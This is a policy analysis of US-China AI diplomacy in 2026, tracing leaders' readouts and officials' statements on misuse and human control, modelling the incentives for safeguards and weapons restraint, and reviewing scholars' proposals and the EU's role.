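Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), has the same title as the one from May but includes a full paragraph on AI. In it, Xi proposes that the two sides continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He adds that AI must remain under human control.

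The readout does not identify who might misuse AI or give an example of misuse. Its wording could cover a terrorist, a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service, or China's or America's own agencies. It also does not define human control, and Xi may have meant control of military systems, civilian ones or both. The readout describes no action that China would have to stop.

China's two accounts of the meeting differ slightly. In the readout, Xi says the two countries "can" jointly prevent misuse. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further when he summed up the visit. He said that both presidents had agreed to jointly prevent misuse and abuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

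Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, notes that the White House had not yet published its own readout by the morning after the talks. The Chinese readout attributes to Trump the view that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it.

Trump's own public statements that week were different. Two days after rejecting global controls on AI at the UN, and hours before meeting Xi, he wrote that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too. Earlier in the month, he had called fears about AI a hoax.

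Trump was partly right about China, whose foreign ministry had recently rejected American companies' calls to slow the development of the most advanced models and warned against "fear-mongering". But a government can oppose a slowdown and still want rules on misuse. Xi, standing beside Trump at the White House, said both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and ensure it always remained under human control.

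#### The two lists of results

The clearest common text came at the end of the visit, when both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The White House issued its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China released *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) through Xinhua. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments, which are nearly identical:

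- The countries established a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI.
- They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

These passages do not mention misuse, non-state actors or military AI, so they do not include the agreement to prevent misuse together that Wang claims the presidents made. The governments also did not define "incident". Bessent's proposal in New York concerned incidents that could affect national security, but neither text contains that condition.

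The Chinese and American texts differ slightly. The Chinese text places the next exchange "in" November 2026 and the American one "by" November. According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's list uses "AI" throughout and includes no agreement on terminology.

Besides its eight results, China announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments described this as speeding up work on military crisis communications. The announcement does not connect the memorandum to AI. The memorandum could help if an AI system caused a military emergency, but it does not restrict the use of such systems.

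### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York in the week of 9 November. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he wanted the two sides to share their practices for testing advanced models before release and expected them to alert each other to serious incidents. He also spoke of keeping "human judgement firmly in command of the technology".

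Bessent acknowledged that the countries' interests "will not always coincide" and that their approaches would not always converge. His speech contained no commitment to slow or limit AI development. Exchanging test methods could help both countries prevent misuse by non-state actors, since testers need to know whether a model will help an amateur make a pathogen. But each government could also learn what the other's models can do, which may be one reason to share only some methods.

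At the same event, Ambassador Xie said that cooperation might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it". In a CBS interview released the week before, Trump had sounded more willing to accept safeguards, saying "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want regulation to put the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. China does have binding rules for public chatbots.

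Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China again called for keeping AI "always under human control".

Bessent gave the most specific description when he spoke to CNBC the next day. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he presents the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. If his account is accurate, the agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement, because it would apply to military operations in general and not just to nuclear weapons.

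But Bessent described the agreement in at least two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a drone can find and attack a single vehicle by itself, the broader version would require a person to take part in the decision to attack, while the narrower one would allow an officer to approve the whole operation and leave each target to the drone.

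The broader version, but probably not the narrower one, would also conflict with the Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. Bessent did not explain how much involvement was necessary, or how either country could check on the other.

Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found that none of the written statements released after the talks contained the agreement. Bessent's account could still be accurate, since leaders sometimes reach oral understandings before their officials settle the wording, and China's call for human control is compatible with what he said. But neither China nor the White House has published the commitment he described.

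Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he called for American companies to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He was referring to the models' origin, and Reuters does not report him saying whether the attackers were criminals or state hackers.

The presidents' next planned meeting is the G20 summit that the United States is due to host in December 2026.

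### The commitments side by side

| Date | Text or statement | Misuser named | Commitment on non-state misuse | Commitment on the states' own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Separate accounts of the Geneva talks | China, in the American account | None | None |
| November 2024 | Both readouts of the Lima meeting | Nobody | None | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence in developing military AI |
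| 14 May 2026 | Bessent on the Beijing summit | Non-state actors | A planned protocol of best practices | None |
| 19 May 2026 | Chinese foreign ministry spokesman | Nobody | None; confirms a dialogue | None |
| 20 September 2026 | American proposal in New York | Nobody | None | Notification of incidents affecting national security |
| 24 September 2026 | Chinese readout of the White House talks | Nobody | Xi proposes joint prevention of "misuse and abuse" by anyone | A general call for human control |
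| 26 September 2026 | Both governments' lists of results | Nobody | None; sets up a dialogue | A channel for communicating about AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Bessent's speech in New York | Nobody | Exchange of testing practices, which could help | He expects alerts about serious incidents |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent on the Shenzhen meeting | Nobody | None | Human involvement in military decisions, or at least major ones; not in the written statements |

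## Do the great powers share a concern about misuse? The argument premise by premise

Governments can want the same thing without having promised it to each other, so the short list of American and Chinese commitments does not settle whether the great powers share a concern about AI misuse. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The EU, the United States and China warn AI developers about the same dangers.
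2. They fear the same misusers.
3. Each of them would lose if those misusers succeeded.
4. Therefore they have a common interest, and it can support joint standards.

The claim that the great powers share a concern about misuse is weaker or stronger depending on who counts as a misuser. In the weak version, each power wants to keep terrorists and criminals from getting a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks. In the strong version, each wants to prevent AI from aiding weapons misuse by anyone, including foreign governments and its own government.

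Most people who make the argument defend only the weak version. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* bases the case for cooperation on both countries' interest in preventing attacks by individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations. Zheng Lefeng of Tsinghua University, replying to Chan in the same collection, states more explicitly that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors, not to constrain each other's AI development.

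The weak version is largely right about biological weapons and doubtful for many cyberattacks. The strong version already fails at the second premise.

### Premise 1: the same dangers

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, reports that policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same few risks: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds rough agreement on which models need extra scrutiny. South Korea and China both use a reference point of about 10^26 training operations, and a draft American bill proposes a similar one. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, so some models are subject to the EU's strict duties but fall below the thresholds used elsewhere.

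For CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, the premise is true, apart from differences at the edges such as China's inclusion of missiles.

But two governments can list the same danger and have different culprits in mind. To show that cyber escalation is a common worry, GCSP says that government analysts have caught hostile states using advanced models to automate attacks. American companies and officials count China among those states. If Washington worries about Chinese hackers and Beijing about American ones, both will list "cyberattacks" without agreeing on whose attacks are the threat.

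### Premise 2: the same misusers

All three regimes cover terrorists. China has also repeatedly used the threat description from its Global AI Governance Initiative. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the chair's statement at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against abuse by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. Bessent made a similar point in May about keeping powerful models from non-state actors.

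But governments disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists, and China objected. Chinese officials also use the term "extreme forces" for people whom American officials would consider peaceful.

Whether the two countries need an agreed definition of a terrorist depends on what they want to do together. Chan proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse to do, which need no such definition because refusals apply to every user. Chan also proposes that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including their prompts and the groups they may belong to. The definition matters a great deal for this second proposal, because an American company that passed on details of Uyghur users whom Beijing called extremists might help the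 police find dissidents.

The larger problem is that each government counts the other among its chief cyber threats. Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he warns that Chinese cyberattacks and military and intelligence operations using AI may soon be the largest threat to the security of the United States and its allies. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls China's advanced AI systems themselves a serious and growing threat.

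Chinese officials have similar fears about American models. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, they worry that the United States could turn Anthropic's Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. They also resent that Anthropic denies China access even for ordinary use. Xiao adds that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

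So the premise is half true for cyberattacks. Both governments would like to stop criminals, but a standard that covered only criminals would leave out the attacker each fears most. Biological weapons are less divisive, despite American doubts about China's compliance with the treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the coming talks, suggests that CBRN risks may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither country wants knowledge of these weapons to spread to third parties. It describes cyber operations as particularly sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure.

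### Premise 3: each power would lose

Even people who distrust China accept this premise for pathogens. McGuire writes that a biological weapon that a non-state actor made using AI could be catastrophic for both countries, and that dealing with such risks will require long-run cooperation. An engineered virus released in either country could reach the other within days.

Not every attack would spread like that. A nerve agent attack on the Shanghai metro would be a disaster for China but would do little harm to the United States. Cyberattacks vary even more in their reach. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars' warning that a cyberattack which shut down much of China's manufacturing would affect the whole world, much as the COVID pandemic did. At the other extreme, a country that shelters a ransomware gang loses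 nothing if the gang attacks only foreign hospitals, and its government may privately welcome the harm to a rival.

Chan also argues that an attack on one country could harm both because attackers can disguise where it came from. If a terrorist group shut down an American power grid and left traces pointing to Beijing, the two governments might retaliate against each other before anyone found the mistake. This is a good argument for an emergency channel, and it applies to attacks that would otherwise hurt only one side.

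### From common losses to common interests

Both powers would lose from an attack, but it doesn't follow that they will commit resources to preventing one or that they need each other's help. A simple model illustrates this. Its numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

Suppose two powers each decide whether to require safeguards on the models their companies release. Each power that doesn't require them adds a 20% chance per year of a terrorist attack, and each power loses 10 in an attack. Each power therefore loses an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 a year if one of them goes without safeguards, and 4 if both do. A power that requires safeguards also pays for them. The table gives each power's total expected loss per year.

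| | Safeguards cost 1 | Safeguards cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both powers require them | 1 each | 3 each |
| Only one power requires them | 3 for that power, 2 for the lax one | 5 for that power, 2 for the lax one |
| Neither requires them | 4 each | 4 each |

If safeguards impose a loss of 1 on a power, it should require them whatever its rival does. Requiring them reduces its total loss from 4 to 3 if the rival is lax, and from 2 to 1 if the rival is careful. The two governments have a common interest but do not need an agreement to act on it.

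When safeguards cost 3, adopting them raises a power's total cost from 4 to 5 if its rival is lax and from 2 to 3 if its rival is careful, so acting alone is a mistake. Yet both powers would prefer joint action, at 3 each, to joint neglect, at 4 each. In this model, a power gains by acting alone when safeguards cost less than 2, and both gain by acting together when safeguards cost less than 4. A power needs the other's cooperation only when safeguards cost between 2 and 4.

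In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "AI safety in parallel", an approach that fits cases where a state gives up little. Each country reduces risks because it considers this essential to its own security, regardless of what the other does. Talks help both countries get better at safety and let each see what the other is doing. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have it.

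#### When terrorists can choose their model

The model assumes that one careful power halves the risk. Chan's warning about "safety arbitrage" is a reason to doubt this, because terrorists can look for whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. In the extreme case, one lax power is as bad as two, and the chance of an attack is 40% unless both powers act.

This makes acting alone useless, even when safeguards mean a loss of only 1. A careful power with a lax rival would lose that 1 and still expect to lose 4 from attacks. But if its rival is careful, a power would lose only 1 by being careful too, compared with 4 if it cheated. Each government therefore only needs to be confident that the other is doing its part, and exchanging testing methods might be enough for that.

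The real situation is probably somewhere between these cases. MacCarthy and Schonander mention an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Since anyone can download Kimi, stricter refusals in American chatbots would do little to stop a terrorist who knew about Kimi. They would still help where American models are more capable than Kimi.

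#### When an attack hurts only one country

Premise 3 can also fail. Suppose each attack harms only one of the two powers, with equal chances. Each side then loses an average of 1 a year to a lax power, instead of 2. A power that adopts safeguards alone spends 1 to avoid losing 1, so it gains nothing. If both powers adopt them, each spends 1 to avoid losing 2. So the more local the damage, the more the two governments need an agreement to protect each other.

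#### When a government cares about its lead

A government might also care more about its position relative to its rival than about its own losses. If both powers lose 10 in an attack, the gap between them stays the same, but if only one pays for safeguards, it falls behind. A government that cared only about the gap would therefore refuse even the cheap safeguards unless its rival paid for them too.

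McGuire thinks the risk of falling further behind the United States drives China's AI priorities much more than the risk that non-state actors will misuse a model. Some American statements have the same emphasis. *MAD problem* (2026) reports that Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Trump has repeatedly argued against stronger regulation on the ground that China could overtake the United States.

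Both governments care about preventing misuse as well as about their lead in AI. China requires public chatbots to be registered and tested, and American companies, with their government's encouragement, refuse many requests for help with weapons. But concern about the lead makes the drawbacks of every safeguard seem larger than they are.

### Giving up weapons is a different problem

The strong version of the argument would require governments to restrain themselves. Suppose each power has an AI capability for its own weapons work, such as a model that plans attacks on foreign networks. Each year, keeping it benefits the owner by 4 units and harms the rival by 5.

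| | B keeps its capability | B gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its capability | Each loses 1 | A gains 4, B loses 5 |
| A gives it up | A loses 5, B gains 4 | Each gets 0 |

Each power gains 4 by keeping the capability, whatever the other does, so both keep it. But each also loses 5 because its rival has it, for a net loss of 1, so both would be better off if neither had it.

Expensive safeguards created a similar trap, but the temptation to cheat is much greater when the powers agree to give up the weapons capability. A power that secretly breaks that agreement gains 4 a year, and its partner loses 5. A power that secretly breaks an agreement to require safeguards costing 3 gains only 1 a year, and its partner loses 2.

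Suppose the partner discovers the cheating after a year and stops complying too. From then on, the cheater is worse off by 1 a year than if the agreement had survived, whichever agreement it broke. That loss wipes out the gain from cheating on safeguards in one year, and the gain from cheating on weapons in four. If cheating on weapons stays hidden for five years, the cheater stays ahead for another twenty. An agreement on weapons therefore needs a way to discover violations quickly.

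#### What outsiders can check

Cheating on safeguards is also easier to discover. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and ask it for help with a pathogen, as the testers of Kimi K2.5 could. If a developer weakens a model's refusals, outsiders can find out without an inspection. American models are harder for China to check. Brookings reports that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, so people in Beijing must largely rely on what Americans tell them about its safeguards.

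Outsiders cannot test a defence ministry's own model. Partly for this reason, the think tank R Street recommends that the United States talk to China but not sign any agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a massive scale, while the countries that complied did not know they were falling behind.

R Street's other example, Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, is weaker. The members had spent twelve years building their fleets around the system's limits on battleships. But battleships are hard to hide, and Japan announced its withdrawal. The case shows the danger of relying on an agreement that a rival can leave, and better verification would not have removed that danger.

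Verification of military AI would have to be intrusive. *MAD problem* mentions inspections, or reports on data centre activity to an umpire like the International Atomic Energy Agency. During the Cold War, American and Soviet experts worked together on methods for checking arms agreements, including satellite monitoring and on-site inspection, and MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a precedent for exchanging safety tests. The precedent is less useful for checking military AI, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show what a data centre is computing.

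The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons needed none of this. A government that considers it dangerous to let a machine launch its missiles gains nothing by keeping that option. Brookings similarly argues that the two countries negotiated when to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for it. McGuire thinks nuclear launch decisions are probably the only military use of AI where this could happen. If so, the statement is poor evidence that the two powers would give up a capability they value.

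### What agreement at little cost reveals

What a government gives up is usually better evidence of its priorities than what it says, and a government gives up nothing by condemning terrorists who want pathogens. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under Biden, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unenthusiastic about putting AI safety on the leaders' agenda until it gradually realised there was "no major downside".

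Some American sceptics go further. *MAD problem* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden administration official, as saying that China's stated concerns are performative and serve "to make the Americans look bad". The evidence for this includes the 2024 talks in Geneva, where, according to people familiar with them, Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. If that account is right, China valued chips more than a conversation about safety. Its concern could still have been sincere, since a government can worry about terrorists and also try to get something for discussing them.

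Governments' choices about safeguards that conflict with their other goals are better evidence of their concern about misuse. Restrictions on open-weight models would probably do more than most measures to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. But China relies on open models to spread its technology at home and abroad, and the Trump administration also encourages them for their "geostrategic value", as Brookings notes. Neither government has been willing to give up these benefits. In the model's terms, both accept safeguards with a cost of 1 and hesitate over those with a cost of 3.

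The June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models, one of the most burdensome American measures that year, reflected the Commerce Secretary's concern about foreign military intelligence. So when the American government made a large sacrifice to prevent misuse, it was worried about states at least as much as terrorists.

Shared wording is also weak evidence of how the two governments rank their worries, since a government can sincerely hold a concern and still give it low priority. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

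#### What can be said in reply

An agreement that is easy to reach may still be useful. Safeguards on public models also hinder states, so a standard aimed only at terrorists would achieve part of the strong version's goal, mainly against countries that cannot easily run their own models.

Narrow agreements can also survive when relations between the governments that signed them worsen. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They find that such talks survive when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks have survived, but they have not produced much trust. They did not prevent a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese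 fighter in 2001, and China suspended them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024.

Finally, civilian AI rules are poor evidence of what a state wants, because their drafters cannot speak for its army. This defends China against the charge of bad faith, but it also means that nobody can cite those rules as proof that China and the United States share a concern about state weapons programmes. That proof would have to come from the people who run the programmes.

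### What scholars and former officials recommend

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks the two governments should have some contact with each other. Participants disagree about how much to ask for and whether to talk or apply pressure first.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander make the most modest proposal. In their July essay for Brookings, they propose that technical experts from both governments exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. The agenda would include cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions, and the talks would exclude export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models. They might agree on red lines later, once they had rebuilt some trust. This is a programme for the weak version, and it relies on each country's wish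 to protect itself.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by Brookings, suggests a more ambitious "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Most of these red lines would restrict the two governments themselves, so the proposal goes some way towards the strong version. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase.

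The Asia Society briefing, which draws on Triolo's work, describes a more practical obstacle, the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, NIST's AI centre knows how to test advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The security agencies have more power but less testing experience. China has no single body with a clear mandate to evaluate dangerous models. Even if the two presidents agree to cooperate, there may be nobody on either side with both the ability and the authority to do it. The briefing estimates that the process will take at least one to two years.

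McGuire favours a dialogue limited to safety, together with "maximum pressure". The United States would close the loopholes in its export controls and try to extend its lead, which McGuire estimated at eight months in the spring of 2026, to eighteen or twenty-four months. China would then have more to fear from American AI and more reason to accept limits on both sides. It would also be more likely to comply, because better American models would make cheating easier to detect. Until then, McGuire thinks an effective agreement cannot be reached and any limits would be impossible to verify.

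A serious difficulty with McGuire's plan is that a wider technological gap might make China less willing to sign an agreement. *MAD problem* reports the view of Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior partner. Memories of the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made officials wary of being locked into second place. McGuire could answer that the Soviet Union negotiated seriously only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened it. But the crisis also frightened the United States, and McGuire's plan is meant to frighten only China.

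#### Chinese proposals

Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. As part of that cooperation, she suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. Criminals will not observe such lists, so they would make sense mainly as promises between governments. Xiao's proposal therefore moves from the easy subject of terrorists and criminals to the harder one of state hacking. This may be the most promising route from the weak version to the strong one, but both governments might lose interest once the subject becomes state hacking.

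Xiao also writes that Beijing, her own side, has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, which has left the United States to shape much of it. She blames both governments for contradictory policies and asks them to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao would like the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. In the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he acknowledges that verification problems and a lack of trust make military subjects difficult. He advises the governments to build on principles they already accept instead of rushing into detailed military talks. They might extend human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, starting with unofficial discussions of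 which systems to include.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets firmer conditions in *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026). She agrees that AI could give small malicious groups destructive power that only states used to have, and that both China and the United States are potential targets. But she says China cannot accept American test results as an international standard, or safety evaluations that become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of model weights and training data. Testers could still check whether a public model helps terrorists with weapons, since they can judge it by its answers. Her conditions would be a serious obstacle to any agreement on weapons restraint, which might need inspections at least as intrusive as the audits she rejects. McGuire and Cai start from opposite national positions, but both find that an acceptable way to verify such an agreement is missing.

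#### Suspicion of the talks themselves

Some Chinese observers suspect that Americans use safety to hold China back. In an interview published by Fudan University in August, Cai discussed a pressure campaign against Chinese technology that has continued through three American administrations. When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and tight controls on chip sales to China in a September essay, the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Others worry that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese secrets.

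Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended the dialogue at an event in July because it would show the United States where Chinese AI was going. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That remark would give Chinese officials good reason to send diplomats instead of engineers to the talks.

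American suspicion is mostly about bargaining. Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any deal that trades "chips for safety", and Sheehan would walk away if that were all Chinese officials wanted. Sheehan argues that a country will be half-hearted about safety measures it adopts as a concession. This is persuasive for measures that protect the country itself, but less so for expensive safeguards and weapons restraint, where each side gives something up only because the other does. Refusing every trade keeps both sides sincere, but it also limits the talks to what both governments would have done anyway.

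### Where the EU fits

The EU takes no part in the bilateral talks, although an attack with a pathogen would harm Europeans as much as anyone. European experts do talk to Chinese ones. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four unofficial meetings in 2024 and 2025 on the risks of military AI. In one scenario, a military system mistakes a civilian ship for a threat and sets off a wider confrontation. The participants discussed how to prevent escalation and keep humans in control. These meetings were therefore about states' own conduct, which the official American and Chinese talks have barely touched. But the participants were experts, and the organisers only recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers in future.

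The EU's main contribution to preventing misuse by terrorists is its law, because both Chinese and American developers can lose access to the European market if they break it. This could change the incentives in the model above. Suppose safeguards cost a power 3, but without them its companies would lose European sales worth 1.5. The net cost of safeguards is then 1.5, which is less than the 2 they save in expected losses from attacks, so a power that would otherwise have waited for its rival has a reason to act alone.

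European law cannot do this for every model. A company might add safeguards only for its European customers, or stay out of the European market. Once a company publishes a model's weights elsewhere, a terrorist can download them regardless of what the Commission decides. The EU is most useful where companies want European customers and use the same safeguards everywhere.

The EU can do much less for the strong version, because national security remains the member states' responsibility. It could not promise on their behalf that no European army would use AI for offensive cyber operations. For the same reason, France would have to join in its own name if the nuclear statement were extended to other nuclear powers, as Sun proposes.
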